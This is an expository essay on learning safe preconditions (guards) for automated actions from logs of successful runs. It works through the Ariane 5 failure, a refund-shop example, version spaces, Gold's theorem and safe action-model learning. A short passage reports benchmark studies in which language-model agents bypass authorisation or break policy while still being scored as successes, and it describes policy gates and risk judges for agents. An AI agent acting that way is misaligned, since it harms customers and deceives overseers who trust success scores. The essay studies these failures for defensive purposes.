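# Inferring When an Automated Action Is Safe from Records of Successful Runs

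## Guards, traces and safe application

Software can learn to automate a task from records of earlier runs, which describe the situation, what a person or program did, and the result. The software also needs a test, which programmers call a guard or precondition, to decide whether to apply the action in a situation that isn't in the records. Creating this test is usually harder than copying the action. Records of successful runs show that the action worked where someone chose to use it, but they contain no direct evidence of where it would stop working. Engineers who reuse code because of its good record lack the same evidence, and the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket is a well-documented example.

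On 4 June 1996 an Ariane 5 launcher left its flight path about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) attributes the failure to the inertial reference system, which measures the launcher's attitude and movement. Its software was almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One routine converted a 64-bit floating-point number, which depended on horizontal velocity, into a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The routine kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, and on Ariane 4 the number could not reach that limit in that time. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster, so the number overflowed. The back-up unit shut down, and the active unit followed within a tenth of a second because it ran the same code.

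The engineers had identified seven variables at risk of overflow. They protected four and left three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload under 80%. They reasoned that the three either had physical limits or had a large margin of safety, which was true of horizontal velocity on Ariane 4. The Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the three, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. On Ariane 5 the routine served no purpose after lift-off. The Board presumed it was kept because nobody thought it wise to change software that had worked well.

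Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, called this a reuse specification error. The limit appeared in an obscure part of a document but not in the code, where a single line could have required the value to stay below a maximum. They thought such a line would probably have saved the flight, since any competent quality team would have checked every call against it. That may be a little optimistic, because a written limit helps only if someone compares it with the new conditions, and the partners had left out the new trajectory. The Board agreed that a declared operating limit would have exposed the mismatch. The corrections in ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) include simulations of real trajectories on the unit's own electronics.

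Unlike the Ariane code, several kinds of software are now learned from logs. Robotic process automation replays recorded clicks and keystrokes in office programs. Program synthesis from demonstrations searches for a short program that reproduces what a user did in a few worked examples. More recently, agents built on language models have begun to store their past runs as reusable skills. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, keeps a library of such skills as code, and *PreAct* (Li, 2026) describes an agent that compiles a successful run on a phone or desktop into a small program and replays it later. The attraction is mostly speed and cost. None of these methods includes the engineer's argument about margins of safety, so the software has to get its guard from somewhere else.

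### An automatic refund

Take a shop that wants to pay refunds automatically. Its log holds six refunds, all successful.

| Refund | Amount (€) | Days since delivery | Item scanned back | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 3 | yes | card |
| 2 | 35 | 10 | yes | card |
| 3 | 50 | 7 | yes | card |
| 4 | 80 | 12 | yes | card |
| 5 | 15 | 1 | yes | card |
| 6 | 60 | 14 | yes | card |

The true rule, which the learner never receives, is that a refund is safe if the shop has scanned the returned item, at most 30 days have passed since delivery, and no chargeback is open. A chargeback is a customer's request that the bank reverse the original card payment, so a refund made while one is open can pay the customer twice. The log has no column for chargebacks. In this example, none of the six customers had one open. Four new refund requests then come in.

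| Case | Amount (€) | Days since delivery | Item scanned back | Payment | Open chargeback (not logged) | Refund safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 9 | yes | card | no | yes |
| B | 45 | 20 | yes | card | no | yes |
| C | 40 | 5 | no | card | no | no |
| D | 30 | 4 | yes | card | yes | no |

Case A resembles the logged refunds in every column. Case B comes later than any logged refund, but the rule still allows it. In case C, the item is missing. A program that reads only the logged columns could not distinguish case D from an ordinary refund. A great many guards fit the six successes, but they give different results on cases like these.

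### Sound and complete guards

A trace records the states seen in one run, the actions taken with their arguments, and the outcome. *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026), which presents a system that turns agents' logs into mostly fixed workflows, also includes the user's request and some metadata. It allows for traces that keep each call's arguments but drop the outputs, which it describes as common in deployed logging. A positive trace comes from a run that the log marks as successful. A negative trace is one in which the action failed or did harm. Each row of the shop's log is a positive trace reduced to four facts about the state, with "pay the refund" as the action. The shop has no negative traces.

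The safe set, written $S$ below, contains every situation in which applying the action would be safe, whether or not anyone logged that situation. It contains situations rather than actions because the same action can be harmless in one situation and damaging in another. For example, *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026), a study of safety in language-model agents, replays the same script of actions in two simulated worlds that differ in one policy fact, such as whether an approval exists, and checks each world for violations.

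A guard $g$ accepts some set of situations $A(g)$. It is sound if it accepts only situations in the safe set $S$, so that $A(g) \subseteq S$, and complete if it accepts all of them, so that $S \subseteq A(g)$. A guard with both properties accepts exactly the safe set. Either property is easy to get alone, since a shop's guard is sound if it refunds nobody and complete if it refunds everybody. The test "scanned back, and at most 30 days since delivery" is also complete, and much more useful than refunding everybody, but it is unsound because it accepts the unsafe case D. Accepting an unsafe case is a false acceptance, and refusing a safe one is a false refusal.

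The two properties come from work on automated planning, where an action's precondition is a set of facts that must all hold, and a learner tries to recover that set from demonstrations. Aineto and Scala (2024), in *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*, show that a sound model yields only plans that work but often discards valid ones, while a complete model finds a plan whenever one exists but may also propose plans that fail. The refund case differs because an unsafe refund executes normally, whereas a negative demonstration in their setting is an action that could not execute, which any observer would notice.

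*Automatic Inference of Necessary Preconditions* (Cousot, Cousot and colleagues, 2013) draws a parallel distinction for program code. A program is correct whenever a sufficient precondition holds, and it always goes wrong when a necessary precondition is violated. If "correct" means "safe", a sound guard is a sufficient condition and a complete guard is a necessary one.

An action's weakest precondition for a given result is the condition that holds in exactly those starting situations from which the action is certain to finish with that result. Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, used it to calculate guards. For example, if a program must set $m$ to the larger of $x$ and $y$, the weakest precondition of the step $m := x$ is $x \geq y$, so that inequality becomes the step's guard. If the result were "no harm done", the weakest precondition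 would describe the safe set. But the calculation requires a written statement of the result and a full account of what the action does. The shop's log contains neither, and part of a refund happens inside a bank.

### Tests that resemble guards

A learner can easily pick up another kind of test from a log instead of a guard. One such test is a postcondition, which describes the situation after the action. For a refund, the postcondition is that the money has reached the card and the order shows as refunded, which is true after both good and bad refunds.

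An invariant has to hold before and after every step. Dijkstra's program for the greatest common divisor repeatedly subtracts the smaller of two numbers from the larger. Each subtraction leaves their greatest common divisor unchanged, so the final answer is right. In the shop, an invariant might be that total refunds on an order never exceed what the customer paid. Paying €40 in case C would satisfy this invariant even though the item is still at the customer's house.

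A branch condition determines which action a program takes. If the shop refunds card purchases to the card and voucher purchases to store credit, the payment type determines where a refund goes, but not whether one is due. Dijkstra's guards cover both decisions, since a program may take any branch whose guard is true and aborts if no guard is true. The two decisions are worth separating for a learner, because it can send every refund to the right place and still pay refunds that it should have withheld.

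Another check tests whether the previous step worked. Before typing a name into a phone's address book, PreAct checks that the contact form is open, which catches an unexpected dialog or a stalled network. The shop's equivalent would confirm that the refund form has loaded with the right order number, and all four cases would pass it.

### Successful runs and safe actions

"Success" in a log usually means the run ended in the expected state. If the shop paid the refund in case D, the transfer would go through, the order would show as refunded, and the log would record a seventh success. The second payment might appear only when the bank settled the chargeback, perhaps in a different database.

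*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined runs by three language models on τ-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark that covers shop returns and airline refunds. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes contained a violation. An agent that bypasses authorisation can reach the same final state as one that obtains it, so a score based on the final state cannot distinguish them. The share of successes that contained an unsafe action is presumably lower, because the violations also include unanswered questions and misreported policy. A further limitation is that the judge, GPT-5, was also one of the three models tested.

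A learner that takes every logged success as proof of safety will also treat as safe any unsafe action in those runs that the outcome check missed. *NOMOS* (2026) compiled written policies into automatic gates on agents' tool calls and tested them on the successor to τ-bench. In the airline tasks, a forbidden cancellation corrupts the final database, so the benchmark already scores it as a failure, and the gates raised task success. In the retail tasks, the gates lowered task success slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount. Rescoring the same retail runs so that passes that broke the policy no longer counted showed a significant gain under one reading of the policy's confirmation clause and no change under another.

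### The cost of each mistake

Suppose a clerk's review of a €40 refund costs €2, and paying the refund wrongly loses the whole €40. If $p$ is the probability that the refund is safe, automatic payment is cheaper only when $(1-p) \times 40 < 2$, that is, when $p$ is above 0.95. If the shop could recall a mistaken payment for €4, the threshold would drop to 0.5. A false acceptance costs much more than a false refusal when the action is irreversible, because there is no cheap way to undo it. False refusals are also more likely to be reported, since a customer still waiting for a refund will complain, while one who has been paid twice has little reason to.

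Designers of agent systems have mostly chosen to err on the side of caution. El Yadouni and Li point out that when their system wrongly declines to use a stored workflow, the agent simply does one ordinary run, while a wrong match may execute the wrong procedure. Their system also does not compile a workflow when the traces don't fully determine an irreversible step. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding risks in agents' runs, instructs its judge to lean toward "unsafe" when in doubt, and treats skipping a mandatory check before an irreversible operation as a violation in its own right.

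Caution of this kind has drawbacks, however. Cousot and colleagues argue that sufficient preconditions burden callers too much to suit automatic program analysis, so they look for necessary ones instead. Refusing to act also does little harm only when there is a sensible fallback, such as a shop passing a doubtful refund to a clerk. Ariane 5 was half a minute into its flight, with no one to take over the decision, when its software detected the overflow. The specification then required the processor to shut down, and the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board judged that this decision finally proved fatal. The unit could have kept sending its best estimate of the launcher's attitude.

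## Why successful runs leave the boundary open

A log of successes can show that a guard is too strict, because a strict guard will sooner or later refuse a case that went well. It can't show that a guard is too lenient. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The log contains only situations in which someone took the action.
2. The log marks every one of those runs as a success.
3. The permitted guards include some that accept every logged situation but disagree about situations outside the log.
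4. The learner knows nothing else about which situations are safe.

So the log gives no basis for choosing among those guards. A row can rule out only a guard that rejects it, and none of these guards rejects any row. Premises 1 and 2 describe the shop's six refunds exactly. Whether premise 3 holds depends on what forms of guard the designer allows, and a few forms are narrow enough to be learned from positive examples alone. Most objections dispute premise 4 by adding some fact about how the log was produced.

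### Sixteen guards for six refunds

The narrowest conditions that cover all six refunds, one per column, are these four: the amount is between €15 and €80, delivery was 1 to 14 days ago, the shop has scanned the item back, and the customer paid by card. A guard can include or omit each condition, so there are $2^4 = 16$ guards, from the one with all four conditions to "always", which has none. All 16 accept the six logged refunds. The table shows how many of them accept each of cases A to D and a new case E, a €95 refund on a voucher purchase, ten days after delivery, with the item scanned back.

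| Case | Conditions it breaks | Guards that accept it | Refund safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 16 | yes |
| B | days | 8 | yes |
| C | item scanned back | 8 | no |
| D | none | 16 | no |
| E | amount, payment | 4 | yes |

Cases B and C tie because the late refund and the refund for a missing item each break exactly one condition. A person sees the difference at once because she knows why shops want their goods back. Of the 16 guards, only the four that drop the limit on days and keep the scan get both cases right, and the six rows give no reason to prefer those four.

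Counting how many guards accept each case doesn't help. If a case breaks $k$ conditions, $2^{4-k}$ guards accept it, so twice as many accept the unsafe case C as the safe case E. The counts also depend on which guards the designer lists. None of the 16 guards uses the shop's real limit of 30 days. If the upper limit can be any whole number of days from 14 to 30, or absent, there are 144 guards, and 96 of them accept case B. With the same log, if the largest limit listed is 19 days, there are 56 guards and only 8 accept case B.

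All 16 guards accept case D, so none of them is sound, and more rows without a column for chargebacks would not cure that.

Even on case A, the candidate guards agree only because the form of guard is restricted. The textbook section *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space* considers a learner that permits every possible yes-or-no test. If there are finitely many situations, exactly half of the candidate guards accept any given situation outside the log, because each guard can be paired with another that differs from it only on that situation. Such a learner has no basis for accepting case A, however ordinary it looks. To generalise at all, a learner needs some restriction on the guards, which the designer has to supply.

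*Version Spaces* (Mitchell, 1977) introduced a method for tracking every rule that fits a set of positive and negative examples, and used it in a program that learned rules of chemical spectroscopy. Mitchell explains in the slides for his textbook that the method only needs to store the most specific and most general of these rules, since all the others lie between them. A positive example loosens the specific rules just enough to include it and removes any general rule that excludes it. The most general guard is "always", which excludes nothing, so the upper boundary stays at "always" after any number of successful runs.

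### Learning a language from correct sentences

Linguists study a closely related problem. Suppose a child mostly hears correct sentences, and guesses a language that contains all of English plus some extra word orders. No correct English sentence will contradict her guess. E. Mark Gold's *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967) formalized this kind of learning mathematically, and *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) plainly explains the result and the many misreadings of it.

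Gold's learner receives much more than the shop's does. It gets an endless sequence of sentences that includes every sentence of the language and no incorrect ones. After each sentence, the learner names a language from a fixed class. To succeed, it must eventually settle on the right language, for every language in the class and every order of the sentences. Gold proved that no learner can do this for a class that contains every finite language and at least one infinite one. Johnson describes the underlying pattern more generally, as an endless chain of languages, each containing the last and more, plus the language made up of all their sentences.

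Time limits on refunds have this pattern when the possible guards are "within 1 day", "within 2 days" and so on without end, plus "no limit". Suppose a learner gets every finite limit right. It is shown one-day refunds until it settles on a limit of one day, then two-day refunds as well until it settles on two days, and so on. Each stage must end, or the learner would have failed on that finite limit. The whole sequence contains refunds from every day, so it is a complete log for "no limit", yet the learner changes its guess infinitely often. Any learner that gets all the finite limits right therefore fails on "no limit".

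The proof needs an infinite list of guards, but the shop's has only 16. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) describes Dana Angluin's proof that a class of languages is learnable if each example belongs to only finitely many of them. Any finite list of guards meets this condition. From the shop's 16, the learner can always pick the tightest guard that fits, and its choice will be right once every kind of safe refund has appeared.

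So Gold's theorem does not explain the shop's difficulty, although people often cite it for problems of this sort. The theorem assumes an endless log in which every kind of safe refund eventually appears. The shop has only six rows, and if the clerks never pay after day 14, the learner will never see a refund like case B. Case D breaks another of Gold's assumptions, because the log would record that unsafe refund as a success. The argument from the four premises needs only a finite log and two guards that fit it. Gold's theorem adds that, for some classes of guard, even a perfect and endless log of successes would not be enough to identify the right one.

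In 1980 Angluin found the exact dividing line between the classes that positive examples can teach and those they can't. Each guard $g$ in the class needs a tell-tale, a finite set $T$ of situations that $g$ accepts, such that no permitted guard $h$ satisfies

$$T \subseteq A(h) \subsetneq A(g).$$

Once a guard's tell-tale has appeared in the log, no narrower guard fits. The guard that requires only a scanned item has a tell-tale of one successful refund, which was for €95, paid by voucher, 20 days after delivery, with the item scanned back. This refund rules out every guard that keeps any of the other three conditions. In the endless list of time limits, however, "no limit" has no tell-tale, because any finite set of refunds has a latest day, and a limit set at that day is narrower and still fits.

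A tell-tale is necessary because, for any learner that can learn $g$, there is some finite run of rows after which no further row that $g$ accepts will change its guess. If the true guard is a narrower one that fits the same rows, $g$ will also accept every later row, and the learner will stay wrong. Tell-tales are also sufficient if the learner has a procedure that lists the rows in each one, even if it can't know when a list is finished. It can then go down its list of guards and pick the first that accepts every row so far and whose tell-tale has appeared.

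Success "in the limit" is a weak guarantee for a safety test. Lange and colleagues note that, in general, no procedure can determine whether the learner has reached its final guess. For some learnable classes, the learner must also guess too large a set along the way, and later give up that guess although no example has contradicted it. The shop would therefore pay unsafe refunds for an unknown length of time, and no one could ever declare the guard finished.

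### Checking a proposed guard

Checking a guard that somebody else has proposed may be no easier than finding one. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) studies a problem with the same structure, in which a detector must work out whether a language model produces false statements. $K$ is the set of true statements and $G$ is the set of statements the model produces. The detector receives the true statements one at a time, can test whether any particular statement is in $G$, and must eventually settle on the right answer about whether $G \subseteq K$. If $K$ is the safe set and $G$ is the set of situations a guard accepts, the question is whether the guard is sound.

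They prove that a detector exists for a class of languages exactly when the class is learnable in Gold's sense, so detecting false statements is no easier than learning the language. If the class is learnable, a detector can learn the target language $K$ and then compare the model's statements with it. Conversely, a learner that has a detector can use it to find $K$. The learner first discards every candidate language that lacks some true statement it has seen. This never removes a candidate that contains all of $K$ plus other statements, so the learner also runs the detector on each remaining candidate, as if the candidate were a model's output. The detector eventually flags the candidates that are too large, and the first candidate on the list that passes both tests is then $K$.

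Labelled errors reverse the result. The detector now receives every statement in the domain, marked true or false, and reports a fault as soon as it receives a statement marked false that belongs to $G$. If the model produces any false statement, the detector will eventually receive it with its label. The method works for every countable class, including those that no learner can identify in Gold's setting.

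This contrast applies fairly directly to guards, and it is the best formal reason to want failures in the log. But detection is "possible" only in a weak sense, because the detector answers "no fault" until the first counterexample arrives, which could be tomorrow or in ten years. An expert can mark a statement false at no risk, but a shop that discovers the problem with case C by paying the refund loses €40. The theorem also requires a label for every situation, and Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negative examples a detector needs in practice. Still, one good near miss can rule out many guards. A recorded failure in case C, for example, would eliminate eight of the 16.

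The paper's informal claim that detection from correct examples is impossible for "most" classes should be read with care, and its example is wrong. The example is a class of sets of numbers in which the $i$-th set contains the multiples of $i$, and the paper concludes that this class has no detector. But the smallest member of the $i$-th set is $i$, so a learner that always guesses that $i$ is the smallest number it has seen will eventually be right, and by the paper's own theorem the class has a detector. The mistake doesn't affect the theorems, but it means that a designer has to examine the particular class of guards instead of assuming that detection is impossible.

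In a more encouraging line of work, the learner only has to produce new correct examples, not identify the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved in 2024 that this is possible in the limit for every countable class of infinite languages. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration*, extended the result to the case where only an infinite part of the true language ever appears, which is closer to what a log contains. If the visible part has density $\alpha$ in the true language (roughly, its long-run share along a fixed list), an algorithm can produce a set of density at least $\alpha/2$, and no algorithm can guarantee more. Such a learner could eventually list safe refunds that nobody has tried, without knowing where the safe set ends. But it would choose which refunds to list, whereas a guard has to rule on every request a customer makes.

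### Preferring the simplest guard

Scientists often choose the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For a log of successful runs, that is the guard "always", which has no conditions. In curve fitting, a curve that is too simple misses some of the points, and those errors count against it. The guard "always" makes no errors on the log, because the log contains no failures.

Some measures of simplicity avoid this result. One adds the length of the guard to the length of the shortest description of the logged rows, given the guard. A tight guard leaves fewer possibilities for each row, so the rows take less space to describe, and with enough rows the total is shorter than it is for "always". But this calculation treats the rows as a sample from all the situations that the guard accepts. That assumes something about how the clerks and customers produced the log, so premise 4 no longer holds.

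Johnson makes a related point about language. Gold's theorem still applies to a learner with a built-in preference, such as favouring more general hypotheses, because the proof covers every possible learner. Some cognitive scientists had suggested that a general preference of this kind would exempt a learner from the theorem. A preference will always produce an answer, but the answer is right only if the preference happens to suit the shop.

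### Collecting more successes

Suppose the shop logs 299 refunds with no failures. If each refund had a 1% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures would be $0.99^{299} \approx 0.0495$. The shop can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. In general, $n$ runs without failure give an upper limit of $1 - \alpha^{1/n}$ at confidence $1 - \alpha$. For 95% confidence this is close to $3/n$, the "rule of three" that *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends to medical reviewers for samples of more than 30. For the six refunds in the original log, the exact formula gives a limit of 39%.

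A record of successful runs is real evidence, and engineers often mean this when they call a program proven. If reviewing a €40 refund costs €2, paying it automatically makes sense when the chance of failure is under 5%, and 59 clean runs are enough to support that at 95% confidence. But that limit applies to the average over runs like those in the log, not to each kind of refund separately.

If one refund in 200 is for an item that never came back, all of those refunds could fail and the overall failure rate would still be only 0.5%. A fair sample of 299 refunds would also have a 22% chance of containing none of them. If the shop automates its refunds and customers discover that the program ignores missing items, such requests may become much more common, and the old average would no longer apply.

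*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) requires that, when software reliability is assessed, each test case be as probable in testing as in real operation. Engineers call this distribution of cases the operational profile. If a log contains only refunds that a clerk had already approved, it has the operational profile of approved refunds.

O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, points out that the runs must also be independent, with a constant probability of failure. If a scheduled job paid the same refund to the same test account 299 times, the shop would have only one useful observation, and the 95% limit on the failure rate would be 95%. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, worked through a less extreme version for a nuclear plant's protection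 system. They found that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic, because software with an unacceptably high failure probability can still be very likely to pass long testing without a failure.

### Treating the absence of failures as evidence

Unscanned refunds could be dangerous even if the log contains no disasters, because clerks may not have tried such refunds or the log may not have recorded the harm.

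*Missing data as data* uses the example of a burglary survey. If 99% of a city's residents answer and none reports a burglary, burglaries are probably rare. If only 10% answer, the absence of reports is much weaker evidence. Likewise, when researchers report that a drug caused no serious harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, in how many patients and for how long.

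The effect can be very large. Suppose that 5% of refund requests are unsafe. If clerks paid all of them and the log recorded every loss, the chance of seeing no failure in 299 requests would be $0.95^{299}$, about two in ten million, and a clean log would be excellent evidence that something in the supposition was wrong. Now suppose that clerks pay only 2% of the unsafe requests, and that the log records one loss in ten. The chance of a clean log rises to

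$$(1 - 0.05 \times 0.02 \times 0.1)^{299} \approx 0.97.$$

The shop would then almost certainly have a clean log, even though one request in 20 is unsafe. The more reliably clerks turn away bad requests, the less the log shows about what would happen without them.

Inferring a limit from the absence of successes also requires an assumption about how the cases arose. The log has no refund after day 14. If requests came in evenly over 30 days and clerks paid all of them, the chance that all six refunds would fall in the first 14 days is $(14/30)^6$, or about 1%. A learner that assumed an even spread would favour a limit close to 14 days. The shop's actual limit is 30 days, and the log more likely has no later refunds because customers send unwanted goods back quickly.

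A learner could wait longer and switch to a narrower guess only after 1,000 further examples have failed to support the wider one. Johnson considers a similar rule for sentences and finds that Gold's theorem still applies. Gold allows the examples to come in any order, so those that support the wider guess can always arrive after the learner has abandoned it. Real customers are unlikely to time their requests to mislead the learner, but a designer who relies on that needs to know something about when they make them.

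### Where successful runs are enough

Successes alone can still justify automation if future cases come from the same source and pass through the same selection as the logged ones. The shop then doesn't need to know where the safe set ends. Suppose a clerk continues to read each request, check the shelf and the bank's notices, and press "approve", while a program only makes the payment. After 299 clean and independent payments, the 1% limit applies to the next payment she approves.

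Reliability assessors have extended this reasoning to systems they release in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", a scheme by Bishop and colleagues. The operator starts with a small deployment, calculates a cautious lower limit on the chance of getting through a fixed further period without failure, and raises that limit after each safe period. The scheme depends on prior beliefs about the software as well as on the clean record. The paper also cites work on when road testing can't feasibly demonstrate the reliability people want from autonomous vehicles. Even under ideal sampling, it takes 29,956 clean runs to support a failure rate below one in 10,000 at 95% confidence.

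But the shop planned to pay refunds without the clerk. Once customers send requests directly to the program, it will receive refund requests like cases C and D for the first time, because the clerk would have stopped them. The 299 clean payments give no upper bound on how often those refunds will go wrong.

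## The tightest guard that fits the log

A learner can protect the shop against such requests by accepting a refund only if it meets every condition that the logged successes had in common. For the shop's log, this rule is the tightest of the 16 guards, which keeps all four conditions. It rejects case C, although no failure in the log indicated that paying it would be unsafe. It also rejects the safe case B, because day 20 is later than any refund in the log.

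### Why the tightest guard is sound

The method depends on the form of guard that the designer permits. A family of guards is closed under intersection if, for any collection of guards in it, the family also contains the guard that accepts only what all of them accept. Guards that join conditions with "and" have this property, because merging several lists of conditions gives another list of conditions. The learner can then take the intersection of all the candidate guards:

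$$A(g_{\min}) = \bigcap_{g \text{ fits the log}} A(g).$$

Every candidate accepts every logged success, so $g_{\min}$ does too. It also lies inside every other candidate, so there is exactly one tightest guard.

Suppose that every logged success was safe and that some permitted guard accepts exactly the safe set $S$. That guard fits the log, and $g_{\min}$ lies inside every guard that does, so $A(g_{\min}) \subseteq S$ and the tightest guard is sound. The proof doesn't depend on how the clerks chose the refunds or how many they paid. This guarantee holds after a single row, whereas the learners in Gold's setting can be wrong for an unknown length of time.

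No learner that is always sound can accept more cases than $g_{\min}$. If $g_{\min}$ refuses a case, at least one candidate refuses it, and that candidate might be the true rule. Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models*, credit Natarajan with observing that the intersection is the best choice when all the examples are positive. Learning theorists call the general method the closure algorithm. So no algorithm could safely accept case B from the shop's six rows and permitted guards. To accept it, the shop would need another kind of evidence or a reason to exclude the guards that stop at day 14.

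If the family isn't closed under intersection, there may be several tightest guards. For example, if the designer permits only one condition per guard, "scanned back" and "paid by card" both fit the log, and neither lies inside the other. A learner that picks "paid by card" will pay for the missing item in case C. The learner can still be sound if it may answer with a guard outside the family, because it can then require both conditions.

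### How the permitted form changes the guard

Giving a cautious learner a wider choice of guards hurts the shop, because each additional candidate can only remove cases from the intersection. The table shows the tightest guard for the six refunds under three permitted forms.

| Permitted conditions | A (safe) | B (safe) | C (unsafe) | D (unsafe) | E (safe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One range or value per column, joined by "and" | accepts | refuses | refuses | accepts | refuses |
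| The same, plus any straight-line limit on amount and days together | refuses | refuses | refuses | accepts | refuses |
| Any combination of "and" and "or" | refuses | refuses | refuses | refuses | refuses |

The second form refuses even case A. All six logged refunds also satisfy the inequality $11 \times \text{amount} - 65 \times \text{days} \leq 100$, which requires larger refunds to come later, but case A, at €70 on day 9, gives 185. Nobody would write such a rule for a shop, but if the designer permits rules of this form, nothing in the log excludes it.

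If a guard can use "or" without limit, it can list every logged refund: "€20 on day 3, or €35 on day 10, or ...". This list is the tightest guard, and it refuses any refund that doesn't exactly match a logged one. It refuses case D only because no logged refund was for €30 on day 4.

The guard can still use "or" in a limited way. The designer can treat each pair of alternatives, such as "scanned back or store credit", as a single new condition and join these conditions with "and". With 20 basic conditions there are 190 pairs, so the learner would have 210 conditions to consider instead of 20.

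### Learning a model of an action

Researchers in automated planning have used the same idea to learn complete models of actions, including their effects. *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (Stern and Juba, 2017) considers tasks in which failure has severe consequences or leaves no chance to replan. The learner can't experiment, so it has only records of successful runs. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (Juba, Le and Stern, 2021) later developed the method under the name Safe Action Model (SAM) learning.

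The method describes each state by literals, where a literal is a yes-or-no fact or its negation. For each action, the learner takes these steps:

1. It starts with every literal as a precondition, including both "scanned back" and "not scanned back". No state can satisfy this guard.
2. For each successful execution, it deletes every literal that was false just before the action.
3. It records as an effect every literal that was false before the action and true afterwards.

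The first success deletes one literal from each pair, which leaves a complete description of the state at that moment. Later successes delete more. In one of Stern and Juba's examples, a truck drives from A to B, picks up a package there and delivers it to C. After this run, the learned precondition for driving from A to B requires the package to be at B, though the package's location doesn't affect the drive. The requirement disappears once the log includes a run where the truck makes the same trip with the package somewhere else.

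Juba and colleagues point out that the treatment of preconditions closely resembles Leslie Valiant's 1984 elimination algorithm for learning conjunctions (conditions joined by "and"). The learned guard is sound because each true precondition held before every successful execution, so step 2 never deletes it. The guard therefore contains all the true preconditions, possibly with some unnecessary ones, and any state that passes it also satisfies the true guard.

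Effects need slightly more care. If $s$ is the state before an execution of action $a$ and $s'$ the state after it, the log gives these bounds:

$$\text{pre}(a) \subseteq \bigcap s, \qquad \bigcup (s' \setminus s) \subseteq \text{eff}(a) \subseteq \bigcap s'.$$

The intersections and the union run over all logged executions of $a$. SAM takes the largest possible set of preconditions and the smallest possible set of effects. It can miss an effect this way, but its predictions are still right for the actions it allows. Suppose that paying a refund also closes the order, but every logged order was already closed. The log contains no change from open to closed, so SAM doesn't list "order closed" as an effect. But "order closed" was true before every refund, so it remains a precondition. SAM therefore allows refunds only on closed orders, and these stay closed, as it predicts.

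"Safe" has a narrower meaning in these papers than in the shop. An action model is safe if every action it allows can really be carried out and leads to the predicted state. A planner can use those predictions to avoid harmful states if someone has described which states are harmful. SAM guards the shop against harm only if "success" in the log means the refund did no harm.

### How many successes are enough

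The tightest guard is sound from the first row of the log, so more successes only reduce false refusals. Let $\varepsilon$ be the false-refusal rate the shop will tolerate, and $\delta$ the probability it will accept that the guard's rate exceeds $\varepsilon$. Suppose there are $n$ literals and the log holds $m$ independent successes.

A remaining literal causes a false refusal when it is false in a safe case. If every remaining literal is false in at most a share $\varepsilon/n$ of safe cases, together they refuse at most a share $\varepsilon$. Consider a literal that is false more often than this. The chance that it was true in all $m$ successes, and so remains in the guard, is at most

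$$(1 - \varepsilon/n)^m \leq \exp(-\varepsilon m/n).$$

There are at most $n$ such literals, so the chance that any of them remains is at most $n \exp(-\varepsilon m/n)$. This is no more than $\delta$ when

$$m \geq \frac{n}{\varepsilon} \ln \frac{n}{\delta}.$$

For 20 literals, a refusal rate of 10% and a failure probability of 5%, the formula gives about 1,200 successes.

That is more than the shop needs. Twenty literals describe ten facts, and a guard can require each fact to be true, require it to be false, or ignore it, so there are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ possible guards. If a guard rejects more than a share $\varepsilon$ of safe cases, the chance that it accepts all $m$ successes is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. Adding this bound over all the guards gives a much smaller requirement. The table compares it with the published formulas, applied to a single action with ten facts.

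| Argument | Formula | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| One literal at a time | $(20/\varepsilon)\ln(20/\delta)$ | 1,199 |
| Counting the possible guards | $(10\ln 3 + \ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ | 140 |
| Stern and Juba | $(2\ln 2/\varepsilon)(10 + \log_2(2/\delta))$ | 213 |
| Juba and colleagues | $(20\ln 3 + \ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ | 250 |

The published formulas cover more than preconditions. Stern and Juba allow for actions that never appear in the log, and Juba and colleagues also count the possible effects. Stern and Juba's count seems to leave out the option of ignoring a fact. Including it raises their figure to 294 but doesn't change how the requirement grows. Both papers count whole runs, which may each contain many actions. For a small delivery domain with three actions, Juba and colleagues calculate that 324 runs are enough for 5% on both measures.

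The first argument also works for ranges if each end of a range counts as one condition. The shop's guard then has six conditions: two limits on the amount, two on the days, the scan and the payment type. For the same 10% and 5%, this guard needs 288 successes.

Even with only six rows, the shop can estimate the guard's false refusals by leaving out each row in turn and fitting the guard to the other five. The guard would refuse the €15 refund, the €80 refund and the refund on day 14, because each lies at an end of a range. Three refusals out of six suggest that the guard will refuse many good customers. This test can't measure false acceptances, because every row is a success.

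All these figures depend on future safe cases coming from the same source as the log. If clerks stop at day 14, the guard will reject case B no matter how many of their refunds are logged. Once the program decides which refunds to pay, every new refund in the log will be one the guard already accepted, so the guard will never widen. A single successful refund on day 20 would extend the range, but a clerk would have to handle it.

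### Limits that successes can't teach efficiently

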